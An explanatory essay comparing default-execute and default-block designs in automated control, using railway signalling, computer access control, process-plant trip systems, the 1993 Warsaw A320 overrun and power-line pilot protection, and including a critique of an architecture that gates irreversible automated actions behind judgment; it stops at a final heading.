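# Default-execute and default-block in automated control systems

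## What the two defaults are and where the terms come from

An automated control system carries out actions, such as opening a valve, releasing a payment or running a command on a computer, with little or no human effort at each step. Its designers have to decide what it does when nobody intervenes. A default-execute system carries out an action unless something interrupts it, while a default-block system prevents the action until a stated condition holds. The two usually produce the same result, because the condition holds and nobody objects. They behave differently when a message goes missing, a person fails to answer, or something happens that the designers never considered.

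Nineteenth-century railways used both defaults. Under time-interval working, staff let a train leave a fixed number of minutes after the previous one unless somebody had warned them of trouble ahead. They did not know where the previous train was and assumed it had kept moving. Under the absolute block system, the line is divided into sections, and only one train at a time may enter each. To send a train forward, a signalman rings a code on a telegraph bell to the next signal box. If the section is clear, the signalman there repeats the code, and only then may the first signalman set the signal to let the train proceed. If no answer comes, the signal stays at danger and the train waits.

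### How Britain came to require the block system

On 12 June 1889 an excursion train with about 940 people aboard, roughly two thirds of them children, left Armagh in the north of Ireland on a single-track line that separated trains by time intervals. The train stalled 18 minutes later, just short of the top of a long climb. The railway official in charge decided to divide it, send the front five vehicles on to the next station and come back for the rest. As the driver eased back to get a start, he bumped the rear ten vehicles, and their handbrake did not hold them. They ran about a mile and a half down the hill and struck the next passenger train on its way up, killing eighty people.

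Major-General C. S. Hutchinson held the official inquiry. The Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* includes the station-master's evidence that the required intervals were ten minutes between passenger trains, twenty for a passenger train behind a goods train, and five for a goods train behind a passenger train. The second train left about twenty minutes after the first, twice the required interval, but the first train was stalled ahead of it.

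Hutchinson considered two remedies, block working and an automatic brake. Under block working, the second train would still have been standing at the Armagh platform, since nobody could have reported the section clear. The runaway vehicles would have lost some speed on the gentler track near the station, then hit a stationary engine or run off into the goods yard. Block working would therefore have "considerably mitigated" the collision, in Hutchinson's words, but would not have stopped the runaway. The excursion train had a continuous brake, which acts along the whole train through a pipe, but it was a type that worked only while the pipe was unbroken, so uncoupling the pipe released it. An automatic brake applies itself when the pipe parts, and Hutchinson judged that one would "in all human probability" have prevented the disaster.

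The Board of Trade, the department that oversaw railways, had for years required block working on new lines, but this line had opened in 1864, before the requirement existed. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the minister confirmed on 15 July that the company worked only 23 of its 518 miles on the block system and owned no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August. It gave the Board power to order railways to adopt block working on passenger lines, to interlock their points with their signals, and to fit passenger trains with brakes that were "self-applying" on any failure of continuity. A company had to make these changes only after the Board had heard it and issued an order, and the Board could allow exceptions.

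### The basic terms

In block working, the signal is a gate, the part that checks a condition and holds the action back until that condition is met. Time-interval working had no gate against a train ahead and relied on interrupts. An interrupt is any means of stopping a pending or ongoing action, such as a red flag, a veto or a stop button. Some default-execute systems announce an action and then pause before carrying it out. This pause is called a veto window, and people can stop the action during it.

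An interrupt helps only before the point of no return, the moment after which stopping the action no longer prevents its harm. At Armagh, the crew of the second train saw the runaway vehicles about 500 yards away and braked at once, slowing from about 25 miles an hour to about five before the collision. But the runaway vehicles covered about 400 of those yards while the train covered about 100, and no brake on the train could have slowed them.

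The characteristic error of default-execute is a wrongful execution, an action that the system carried out and should not have, such as the dispatch of the second train from Armagh. The characteristic error of default-block is a wrongful block, in which the system refuses an action that somebody needed or allows it too late. For example, a train may wait at a signal because the telegraph has broken, even though the line ahead is empty. On a railway, a wrongful block usually causes a delay, because a stationary train is normally in its safe state, the condition in which a process does least harm if left there. In other processes, a wrongful block can do more harm.

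### Four situations that need separate answers

Silence, refusal, loss of power or signal, and unforeseen cases are different events, and a design that handles one well may handle another badly. Engineers and managers still often ask whether a system "fails safe" as if one answer covered them all.

Silence means that nobody has answered or no message has come, and the two defaults differ in how they respond to it. Refusal means that somebody has said no. The important distinction is whether the refusal is binding. A person who meets a hard block cannot override it, but can dismiss a soft block, which is a warning. Loss of power or signal means that the check itself has failed. A fail-open gate then lets the action through, and a fail-closed gate blocks it. An unforeseen case is one for which nobody wrote a rule.

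| Situation | Time-interval working | Absolute block system |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The train leaves when the interval ends. | The train waits. |
| Refusal | The train stops if the warning reaches the driver in time. | The train waits, because the next signalman has not accepted it. |
| Loss of power or signal | A dead telegraph carries no warning, so the train leaves. | A dead telegraph carries no acceptance, so the train waits. A signal arm stuck at clear lets it through. |
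| Unforeseen case | The train leaves unless somebody notices and gives warning. | The train waits only if the event also keeps the signalman from reporting the section clear. |

The stuck signal arm was a real danger. At Abbots Ripton in 1876, on an English main line that already had block working, signals failed on the unsafe side in a blizzard and 13 people died in a double collision. The hardware was fail-open even though the rule was default-block. The last row also has an exception. Block working would have guarded against the events at Armagh without anyone having foreseen them, because a train that never leaves the section keeps the section closed. It would not guard against a landslip that fell after the last train had passed, because the signalman would let the next train into the section without knowing about it.

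The line at Armagh combined both defaults. To enter a section, a driver needed either the section's only wooden staff or a ticket from an official who was holding it. While the staff was at one end, no train was allowed to leave from the other, so the line was default-block for trains travelling in opposite directions. It was default-execute for trains following one another. The brakes also released when the pipe parted. Calling the line "safe by default" would have been accurate for head-on collisions between scheduled trains, but not for the accident that happened.

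### Permission in computers and approval by people

The same choice arose separately in computer security. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in shared computers. One was "fail-safe defaults", which means that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier.

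Their first main argument was that a large system contains things nobody has thought about properly, and it is safer to refuse access to those. Their second was that a faulty permission mechanism tends to refuse someone who should get in, which people discover quickly, whereas a faulty exclusion mechanism tends to admit someone who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

The argument about mistakes applies only partly to physical control, because it holds only when refusals do little harm and are easy to notice. Someone who cannot open a file may lose an hour, but an operator whose system blocks the command to open a relief valve will notice immediately and may still be too late. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized this kind of harm in computer systems. They counted denying authorized users access to the system as a security violation in its own right, and they offered their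 principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

When the condition is a person's answer, the vocabulary comes from the study of supervisory control, in which people oversee automated machines. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation in 1978. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. They never intended the scale as guidance for design, he wrote, but people have used it that way.

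*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) gives a ten-level version in which a human supervisor oversees a subordinate, here the automation. At level 1 the supervisor does everything, and at level 10 the subordinate acts alone and ignores the supervisor. The default changes from block to execute between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the subordinate carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves, while at level 6 it allows the supervisor "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". A clear yes or no has the same result at both levels, but an unanswered suggestion is dropped at level 5 and carried out at level 6. From level 7 upwards the supervisor has no chance to veto and learns of the action afterwards or not at all.

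An automated system that waits for approval operates under management by consent, while one that acts but leaves the person free to object operates under management by exception, a term from business. Dekker and Woods quote Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that an assistant should review a manager's reports beforehand and point out any departures from the usual standard. They also make the fair complaint that the scale leaves open how a supervisor should decide when to step in. More evidence makes that decision more accurate, but gathering it takes time, which can make intervening harder or impossible. They examined this problem in experiments with working air traffic controllers.

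### Liu's architecture

Jing Liu coined the terms "Default-Execute" and "Default-Block" in *LERA* in January 2026, though the practices are much older. *LERA* proposes an architecture in which no automated system can take an irreversible action until a judgment has authorized it. Liu defines Default-Execute as the condition in which execution is "structurally permitted unless explicitly interrupted", and Default-Block as the one in which it is "structurally infeasible until judgment is satisfied".

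Liu's version of default-block is narrower than the general one, which can allow an action on conditions such as a clear section of railway or a closed guard on a machine. Liu accepts only a completed judgment, meaning a qualitative determination of whether the action should happen at all. Liu calls working out the best action "optimization" and treats it as a separate task that cannot replace a judgment, however much of it is done.

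The first of LERA's two axioms makes execution depend on "structural permission" rather than capability. A system may have the plan, the computing power and the physical means to act and still be blocked from acting. In Liu's formal version, execution E is defined only if the authorization G(J) has been satisfied, where J is the judgment and G the gate. Execution therefore requires a judgment, but a judgment need not lead to execution.

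The second axiom is that execution is "not the chronological successor of judgment, but its structural consequence". Liu wants the action to be possible only as a result of judgment. An approval that merely comes earlier in a workflow is not enough, because the later step might still run without it.

Two layers put the axioms into effect. The judgment layer, LERA-J, may draw on algorithms, rules and people. It produces a signal about whether execution is permissible but has no power to act. The governance gate, LERA-G, blocks every path to execution until it receives a valid signal, which only LERA-J can generate. Liu calls the two layers together the Judgment Root Node. Liu leaves the choice of judge to whoever governs the system, but holds that for now only people and the institutions they run can answer for irreversible consequences. The architecture will slow some actions, which Liu accepts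 as a deliberate tradeoff.

Liu does not prescribe an implementation or report testing one. Liu's insistence that LERA-G is not an if–else construct is hard to take literally, because a device that passes commands when it has a valid signal and otherwise holds them is a conditional, whatever it is made of. The defensible requirement is that the check sit outside the program it restrains, where that program can neither alter nor bypass it.

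### Is the deficiency new, and is the gate a circuit breaker?

Liu argues that modern systems operate on a Default-Execute assumption, and that the missing place for judgment is a "long-standing but previously unnamed deficiency". Liu supports the first claim with a textbook on feedback control and Charles Perrow's book on industrial accidents, but offers no survey of actual systems. The claim is wrong as a description of automation in general. Block signalling is default-block and was already compulsory on new British lines before 1889. Interlocks, which keep a machine from starting until its guard is in place, are routine in factories. Liu compares LERA-G to an industrial safety interlock, which more or less concedes that engineers already had the structure. The problem also had a name already, at least in computing, where the term "fail-safe defaults" had described both the fault and the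 cure half a century earlier.

More charitably, Liu may mean human judgment in particular. An interlock can confirm that a guard is shut without anyone having decided that the machine should run. But requiring human judgment has precedents too. Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned nuclear launch controls that stay locked until two people have each entered the right command, and in block working a signalman had to accept each train. Liu makes a good criticism of approval workflows, that people can bypass them, downgrade them or fill in the record afterwards, though it describes a poorly enforced gate rather than the lack of one. LERA's useful contribution is probably the pair of names and the demand that designers of newer automated systems build in what railway and machine engineers learned to build in long ago. Liu's argument does not settle the empirical question of how many of those newer systems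 are default-execute today.

Liu likens the Judgment Root Node to a circuit breaker because current cannot flow unless the breaker is closed. The analogy needs more care, because a breaker in service is normally closed. Current may flow through it for years without anyone's approval, and the breaker opens when it detects an overload or a short circuit. In this role it is an automatic interrupt in a default-execute system, the arrangement Liu wants to replace. It acts as a gate only when someone has locked it open, as electricians do before maintenance, so that current cannot return until a person deliberately restores it.

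The circuit breaker analogy also makes the word "closed" confusing. Closing a breaker lets current through, so Liu uses "closure" of the gate for the moment when it allows an action. In ordinary engineering usage, a fail-closed gate blocks the action when something fails.

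## First step: establish what happens if nothing is done

A fail-closed gate protects people only if the process stays safe without the blocked action. A train blocked from moving stays safely stopped, but a chemical reactor whose cooling water is blocked keeps producing heat.

The designer therefore has to ask, for each action, what state the process will be in if that action never happens. The easiest way to find out is to assume the command has been lost, for whatever reason, and trace what the process does next. Some processes settle into a safe state by themselves. Others hold steady for a while and then get worse, like a freezer after a power cut, so the designer also has to work out how long that takes. The answer can also change between phases of operation. For example, the panels that destroy lift on an airliner's wings must stay shut in flight but open promptly after touchdown.

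Even a safe state can involve a good deal of harm. Engineers in process plants call a needless shutdown a "safe failure". In the consultancy Kenexis' *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (2017), Kevin Mitchell and Todd Longendelpher argue that no such failure is truly safe, because an abrupt stop disturbs the process and operators may then have to restart hazardous equipment such as a fired heater. Many accidents happen during startups and shutdowns.

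### De-energize-to-trip and energize-to-trip

A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as valves, all separate from the plant's ordinary controls. When a measurement crosses a limit, the system trips, meaning it moves the process to a safe state. Designers can make a loss of power cause a trip or prevent one.

In a de-energize-to-trip design, losing power causes the trip. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, a short guide from a training company, gives the example of a shutdown valve with a return spring. While powered, a small solenoid valve keeps air pressure on the main valve, and that pressure holds the main valve open against its spring. To trip, the system cuts the power, the air escapes and the spring shuts the valve. A severed cable or a failed air compressor also shuts the valve.

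An energize-to-trip design needs power to trip. Risknowlogy gives the example of a motor-driven valve that is normally shut and has to open to relieve pressure. If the power is off when the valve has to open, it stays shut.

One reactor may need both defaults. Suppose a reaction gives off heat and runs faster as it gets hotter. If the temperature climbs too far, the safety system should stop the feed of raw material and inject an inhibitor, a chemical that slows or stops the reaction. If the power fails, a spring can close the feed valve. But the reactor is still dangerous, because the material already in the vessel goes on reacting and an electric pump cannot inject the inhibitor without power.

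The designer has some freedom to choose the default. *Energise to trip?*, a set of slides for engineers by Foord and Howard, shows inhibitor injection for a single reactor in both forms. The drawing includes a supply of high-pressure nitrogen, which could push the inhibitor into the vessel without a pump, through a valve that springs open when the power fails.

| Protective action | In normal running | When the power fails |
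|---|---|---|
| A spring closes the feed valve | Power holds the valve open. | The feed stops. |
| An electric pump injects inhibitor | The pump stands idle. | No inhibitor enters. |
| Stored gas injects inhibitor through a valve with an opening spring | Power holds the valve shut. | Inhibitor enters, whether or not the reactor needed it. |

Stored gas removes the need for power during an emergency, but any brief power interruption may then ruin a batch. Kenexis (2023) notes that process plants generally prefer de-energize-to-trip, but that energize-to-trip can suit cases where needless shutdowns do real damage, as they can on power lines. Foord and Howard say the choice is traditionally seen as one between safety, which favours de-energize-to-trip, and availability, which favours energize-to-trip. They conclude that the choice is less clear-cut than it looks. Energize-to-trip can work, in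 their judgement, although it is more complex and leaves more room for error, and some systems that engineers class as de-energize-to-trip contain parts that need power.

According to Risknowlogy, the hazard analysis should identify the action that will make the process safe, such as stopping a flow or injecting inhibitor, and the control engineer should then work out how to achieve it. An engineer who starts from a rule that everything must trip on loss of power may design a system that closes the feed valve very reliably but can't be depended on to stop the reaction.

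### Failures that a spring does not cover

De-energize-to-trip protects against the loss of power or air. The Kenexis handbook defines "fail-safe" as the ability to reach a predetermined safe state after a *specific* malfunction. Other malfunctions can leave the power on when it should go off, or leave a valve leaking after its spring has closed it.

Foord and Howard cite figures from a reliability textbook by David Smith. About 80 percent of relay failures are contacts stuck open, 10 percent are coil failures and 10 percent are contacts stuck together. In a de-energize-to-trip circuit, the first two interrupt the current and cause a trip, while contacts stuck together keep the current flowing and prevent one. The same textbook attributes 60 percent of valve failures to "passing", in which fluid leaks through a valve that is supposed to be shut. This is a dangerous fault in the reactor's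 feed valve, and a spring can't stop the leak. In a valve that must open, the same fault does not prevent it from opening.

Sensors also tend to fail in one direction. The Kenexis handbook lists a single failure rate for thermocouples, electrical thermometers common in industry, whatever their use. It counts 95 percent of those failures as safe when the system trips on low temperature, and none as safe when it trips on high temperature. This is probably because a broken thermocouple tends to read low, which causes a needless trip in a system guarding against cold but hides overheating in the reactor. Self-checks can make up most of the difference, since Kenexis estimates that they catch 97 percent of the dangerous failures in the high-temperature case.

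Foord and Howard discuss another remedy for transmitters whose signal drops when they fail, which is to use a reverse-acting transmitter. Its signal falls as the measured quantity rises, so a failed transmitter looks like an emergency and causes a trip. This avoids the extra circuitry of self-checks, but operators and maintenance staff have to remember that the signal is reversed.

### What IEC 61511 asks of energize-to-trip designs

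IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, allows both energize-to-trip and de-energize-to-trip designs. It requires the plant's safety specification to record which one each device uses. "Energize" covers compressed air and hydraulic pressure as well as electricity.

According to Kenexis, clause 11.2.11 of the standard has three main provisions for energize-to-trip systems. The first is that the system must raise an alarm when it loses power, which for air or hydraulics means fitting a pressure switch or transmitter to the supply. The second is that it must detect breaks in its circuits. Some controllers can do this themselves. For others, engineers can add devices that check whether a current flows along the line, though these may not be compatible with the other equipment. The third is a backup supply, such as a separate electrical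 feed or a bottle of compressed air, which the 2016 edition changed from a strict requirement to a recommendation.

The first two provisions deal with a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed. A broken wire in a de-energize-to-trip circuit shuts down the plant, and people find it within minutes. In an energize-to-trip circuit, it has no visible effect until somebody needs the trip. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred permission mechanisms partly because of the same difference in how soon faults are noticed. But an alarm only reports the fault, so the plant lacks that protection until maintenance staff repair the circuit, and its managers have to consider what to use in the meantime.

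For this reactor, the recommended backup supply ought to be a requirement, because a power cut can itself cause the emergency. If the reactor's cooling pumps and its inhibitor pump share a supply, one failure overheats the reactor and disables the inhibitor pump. The Kenexis handbook, in its typical figures for the causes of accidents, puts loss of power at about once in ten years even where a plant has redundant supplies.

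### A default belongs to a named action

Two engineers can describe the same safety valve's default differently and both be right. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), which reprints the IEC's 2003 guidance on the standard, gives the example of a system that closes a valve within five seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. Suppose the valve controls the feed and a spring closes it. One engineer may call the system default-execute because the feed continues unless a trip interrupts it, while another may call it default-block because the valve does not close until the pressure reaches 100 bar. If the power fails, the spring closes the valve, so the system is fail-closed for feeding the vessel and fail-open for shutting the valve.

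The term "default-block" can be confusing because a safety shutdown blocks one action, the feed, by carrying out another, the trip, which has its own condition and ways of failing. Saying that a system is default-block therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which action is meant.

The same guidance distinguishes purpose from action. Its example of a purpose is to keep the pressure in the vessel from exceeding 100 bar, which several systems might do together. An action, such as closing a particular valve in five seconds, is something that one system either does or fails to do. According to the Kenexis handbook, designers should specify the hazard, its causes, the measurements that detect them, the logic, the resulting actions and the time available.

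A usable statement of the default also describes what happens without a command. For the reactor's feed, it might read, "If the valve receives no power, the feed stops, and the vessel is safe as long as the cooling works." For the inhibitor, it might read, "If the pump receives no command or no power, no inhibitor enters, and an overheating vessel gets hotter." The second statement shows where the design needs more work.

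### What redundant channels change

Designers often duplicate the equipment that calls for a trip. A channel is one complete path that can vote for the trip, for example one pressure sensor and its wiring. Engineers write "MooN", read as "M out of N", when a trip needs the votes of at least M of the N channels:

- 1oo1 is a single channel, which trips the process by itself.
- 1oo2 has two channels, and either can cause a trip.
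- 2oo2 has two channels, and both must vote for a trip.
- 2oo3 has three channels, and any two can cause a trip.

The Kenexis handbook gives simplified formulas for how often each arrangement fails on demand, meaning it does not trip when it should, and how often it produces a spurious trip, meaning it trips when it should not. Let λ be the yearly rate at which one channel develops a hidden fault that would stop it from voting, and t the time between full tests, which find and remove such faults. Let s be the yearly rate at which one channel votes for a trip by mistake, and R the time needed to repair the channel.

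A single channel has a hidden fault with a probability of about λu at time u after the last test. This probability rises from zero to λt just before the next test, so its average is λt/2. A 1oo2 system fails on demand only if both channels have faults, which has probability (λu)² and averages (λt)²/3. A 2oo2 system fails if either channel has a fault, so its average is double that of a single channel, or λt. A 2oo3 system has three possible pairs of faulty channels, so its average is three times the 1oo2 figure, or (λt)².

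A 1oo2 system has twice the single-channel spurious trip rate s, because either channel can cause a trip. A 2oo2 system trips spuriously only if one channel gives a false trip signal, at a combined rate of 2s, and the other does the same within the repair time R, with probability sR, so its rate is 2s²R. In a 2oo3 system, any of the three channels can fail first and either of the other two can follow, so the rate is 3s × 2sR, or 6s²R.

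The table uses λ = 0.02 a year, t = 1 year, s = 0.1 a year and R = 0.001 year, or about nine hours.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failing on demand | Result | Spurious trips per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λt/2 | 0.01 | s | 0.1 |
| 1oo2 | (λt)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 0.2 |
| 2oo2 | λt | 0.02 | 2s²R | 0.00002 |
| 2oo3 | (λt)² | 0.0004 | 6s²R | 0.00006 |

Adding a second channel can make a system safer or less safe, depending on the voting rule. In 1oo2 it cuts the chance of failing on demand by a factor of 75 but doubles the spurious trips. In 2oo2 it nearly eliminates spurious trips but doubles the chance of failing on demand. A two-out-of-three vote (2oo3) improves on a single channel in both respects, which explains much of its appeal.

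These formulas leave out common causes, which are single events that disable several channels together, such as a flood or a wrong calibration. They therefore give a spurious trip rate of 0.00002 a year, or one in 50,000 years, which is not credible for a pair of industrial sensors. Kenexis corrects for common causes with a factor β, the fraction of failures that affect all the channels at once, and suggests conservative values of 0.1 for sensors and 0.05 for valves and other final elements. With β = 0.1, the handbook's fuller formulas add βλt/2, here 0.001, to the chance of failure on demand, bringing it to about 0.0011 for 1oo2 and 0.0014 for 2oo3. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from common causes. Spurious trips for 2oo2 and 2oo3 rise to about 0.01 a year, or one in a century.

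The formulas also assume a de-energize-to-trip design, in which valves fail in their safe position and a failed power supply leaves the system de-energized. For the inhibitor pump, the designer has to add the probability that the power is off. A supply that is out for nine hours a year adds about 0.001, several times the 1oo2 figure in the table, and the true figure is higher if power cuts also cause the overheating.

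### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw. This account draws mainly on the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). Every part of the braking system appears to have worked as designed.

An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers (which redirect the engines' thrust forwards) and ground spoilers (panels on the wings that cut lift and press the wheels onto the runway). Spoilers that opened fully just above the runway would drop the aircraft onto it, so a gate held them shut until its sensors indicated that it was on the ground. They could open only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, each under a load of at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning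 faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both main shock absorbers were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition that depended on wheel speed.

Other crews had warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and the Lufthansa pilots came in about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual allowed. A storm front was crossing the airport, and the wind had shifted to blow from behind them. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, with the aircraft banked to the right against the crosswind. The pilot tried the wheel brakes at once, but they did not work. The left shock absorber was not compressed until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers then began to work, followed about four seconds later by the wheel brakes. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres further on. The captain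 in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

The aircraft's excess speed kept the spoilers from opening. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight. That left only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes the two shock absorbers needed between them. Opening the spoilers would have put that weight on the wheels, but they could not open until it was there. Leyman calculated that even a landing with level wings would have delayed braking by about four seconds.

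The alternative condition, wheel speed, did not help. The left wheels were not properly on the ground, and according to Leyman's analysis, the right wheels were sliding on a film of water and never spun up. High speed on a flooded runway kept both conditions from being met, so the second condition provided no redundancy in this case. The simplified formulas omit common causes of this kind.

Blocking the spoilers and reversers is safe in flight, but after touchdown it leaves the aircraft rolling towards the end of the runway at more than 150 knots. To determine whether the aircraft was on the ground, the gate checked for compressed shock absorbers and spinning wheels. For nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway without meeting these conditions, and the crew could not override the gate.

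The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw nevertheless attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. The tailwind was well above the permitted 10 knots, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes, and the Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency way to use the spoilers and reversers when the conditions for them were not met.

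Leyman recalculated the landing with different rules to test how much the gate mattered. His table shows that if the only change had been to let one main gear and the nose gear start the braking, the aircraft would probably have stopped on the runway, at 2,745 metres, with about 55 metres to spare. Some of the inputs were his own estimates, and an error of two or three percent would use up that margin. His text gives 2,510 metres for the same rule change, but the table reaches that figure only by also removing the effect of the water. He also found that keeping to the manual's limits on speed and tailwind would have prevented the overrun, and he thought it was not useful to single out one cause.

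The authorities later changed the condition. *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), from France's Direction Générale de l'Aviation Civile, gave airlines 12 months to activate a function that would reduce braking delays on contaminated runways or in strong crosswinds. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998) describes the function as partially extending the ground spoilers when only one main landing gear is compressed. The US order covered 132 aircraft at an estimated cost of $1,020 each. Neither order names the Warsaw accident, but both closely describe its conditions.

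Phased lift dumping also required the pilots to select reverse thrust on at least one engine. At Warsaw they did so about four seconds after the right wheels touched down. If the right shock absorber stayed compressed, the new rule would have opened the spoilers partway about five seconds sooner than the old one.

Extending the spoilers only partway suits cases where the evidence of touchdown is partial, because it does less harm if the aircraft is not firmly down. Airbus later took the idea further, after the gate had kept spoilers shut when they were needed and opened them when they were not. In 2010, the engineers Stéphane Boissenin and Elisabeth Salavy reported in Airbus's safety magazine, *Safety First*, that some A320-family aircraft had run off runways because their spoilers never opened, and that others had landed hard because the spoilers opened during a bounce. In the hard landings,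 the pilots had kept too much thrust on at touchdown, which held the spoilers shut, and then reduced it during the bounce. If they reduced it within three seconds of the first touchdown, the spoilers opened fully and the aircraft fell from a height of 5 to 15 feet.

Airbus widened the conditions again so that the spoilers would partly open at the first touchdown even with the thrust levers as far forward as the climb setting, which would make the bounce smaller. In simulations of about a dozen severe landings, the change reduced the average load at the second touchdown from 3.2 times the force of gravity to 1.7.

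## Second step: compare the errors each default makes

Once designers know what a process does if an action never happens, they can estimate the harm of wrongly blocking the action and compare it with the harm of wrongly executing it. Records rarely allow a direct comparison of the two defaults, because most systems have only one. High-voltage power lines are an exception, because utilities protect some with default-execute schemes and others with default-block schemes. The action is the same in both, and engineers have estimated how often each scheme goes wrong.

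### The same trip, built both ways

A fault on a power line is typically a short circuit, caused for instance by lightning or a fallen tree. A relay at each end of the line measures current and voltage. When a relay detects a fault, it trips, meaning it opens a circuit breaker at its end. Both breakers have to open to clear the fault.

A relay can't locate a fault exactly, so it can't reliably distinguish a fault just inside the far end of its line from one just beyond it, on the next line. Engineers therefore give the relay two zones. Zone 1 stops well short of the far end, and the relay trips immediately for any fault inside it. Zone 2 extends past the far end, so the relay waits about a third of a second (20 cycles at 60 Hz) to give the relays on the next line time to act first.

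A pilot scheme avoids most of that wait by linking the two relays through a communication channel. Each relay detects whether a fault is ahead of it (toward the protected line) or behind it. An internal fault, one on that line, is ahead of both relays. An external fault just past one end is ahead of the farther relay but behind the nearer one. The relays can therefore distinguish the two cases by comparing directions.

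In a permissive overreaching transfer trip (POTT) scheme, a relay that detects a fault ahead of it sends a permissive signal to the other end of the line. A relay trips fast only if it detects a fault in Zone 2 and receives this signal. In a directional comparison blocking (DCB) scheme, a relay that detects a fault behind it sends a blocking signal. A relay that detects a fault in Zone 2 waits briefly for this signal and trips if none arrives. For the fast trip, POTT is default-block, and the permissive signal is the condition for its gate. Despite its name, DCB is default-execute, since the blocking signal is an interrupt and the brief wait is a veto window.

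| Situation | POTT | DCB |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fault, working channel | Both relays send permission, and both trip quickly. | Neither relay sends a blocking signal, and both trip quickly. |
| External fault, working channel | The nearer relay sends no permission, so the farther one does not trip. | The nearer relay sends a blocking signal, so the farther one does not trip. |
| Internal fault, dead channel | No permission arrives. A relay that detects the fault only in Zone 2 trips late. | Both relays trip quickly. |
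| External fault, dead channel | No permission arrives, and the farther relay correctly does not trip. | No blocking signal arrives, and the farther relay disconnects a healthy line. |

POTT and DCB reach the same result while the channel works. When it fails, POTT may trip late, which is a wrongful block, and DCB may overtrip, which is a wrongful execution.

### How often each scheme goes wrong

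In *Statistical Comparison and Evaluation of Pilot Protection Schemes*, Schweitzer and Kumm (1996) estimated how often each error occurs. They used a Markov model, which lists the states a line and its protection can be in, such as "channel failed", and the rates at which the system moves between them. The model uses these rates to calculate the share of time the system spends in each state.

They applied it to 100 lines with ten faults a year each, or 1,000 faults in all. They assumed that each channel's equipment fails once in 50 years on average and takes four hours to repair. They also assumed that a fault on the line cuts the channel 1 percent of the time, or 0.1 percent if the channel follows a different route. The table includes a third scheme, directional comparison unblocking (DCUB), a hybrid of the other two.

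| Scheme | Chance that a fault cuts the channel | Overtrips per year | Delayed trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| POTT | 1% | 0.022 | 12.20 |
| POTT | 0.1% | 0.022 | 3.20 |
| DCB | 1% | 0.380 | 0.33 |
| DCUB | 1% | 0.022 | 0.33 |

About ten of POTT's 12.20 delayed trips happen because the fault itself cuts the channel, which occurs in 1 percent of 1,000 faults. Most of the rest probably come from channels that had already failed without anyone noticing. With 100 channels that each fail once in 50 years, about two fail every year, and under POTT a failure may go undetected until the next internal fault.

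Schweitzer and Kumm added the two kinds of error together, which gives 12.222 a year for POTT and 0.710 for DCB. They pointed out that this weights the two errors equally and that other weights are possible. Let O be the harm from an overtrip and L the harm from a delayed trip. The yearly harm is then 0.022 × O + 12.20 × L for POTT and 0.380 × O + 0.33 × L for DCB. POTT does better only if 0.358 × O is greater than 11.87 × L, which means an overtrip has to do more than about 33 times as much harm as a delayed trip.

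Both errors are mild in the model. Backup protection always clears the fault within 24 cycles (0.4 seconds), and after an overtrip the breaker recloses successfully within 35 cycles. On real grids, either error can be much worse. The *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western North American grid, describes failed and slow trips as generally the more harmful kind of error. They expose expensive equipment to high current for longer, and replacements can take a long time to arrive. Other breakers may also have to open to clear the fault, which cuts off more of the grid.

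But a needless trip on a heavily loaded grid can do far more harm than 33 delayed trips. ReliabilityFirst's *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026) includes an account of the Brazilian blackout of 15 August 2023 by Ricardo Abboud, an engineer at the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories. An error in protection logic tripped one 500-kilovolt line while the northeast of the country was exporting power close to its limit. The voltage dropped, and 530 milliseconds later another automatic scheme opened four more 500-kilovolt lines. More lines disconnected, the frequency fell, and automatic load shedding cut off 31 percent of the country's demand. The grid operator's studies had not predicted that losing one line would cause this, because the owners' models of their wind and solar farms greatly overstated how much the farms would support the voltage.

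The break-even ratio of 33 also depends on the channel's route. If the channel follows a separate route, POTT has only 3.20 delayed trips a year and the ratio falls to about 8. DCB's overtrip figure assumes that an external fault disrupts the channel only 0.01 percent of the time, which may be too optimistic for older equipment. *Initiatives to Address and Reduce Misoperations* (2018), from NERC, the North American grid reliability organization, describes a utility that traced a significant share of its protection errors to DCB. Some happened when relays tripped for faults on neighbouring lines during momentary "holes" in the blocking signal. If such holes affected 1 percent of external faults, DCB's overtrips in the model would rise from 0.380 to about 2.6 a year. POTT would then be the better choice whenever one overtrip did more harm than about five delayed trips.

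### Why a lost signal should not count as a refusal

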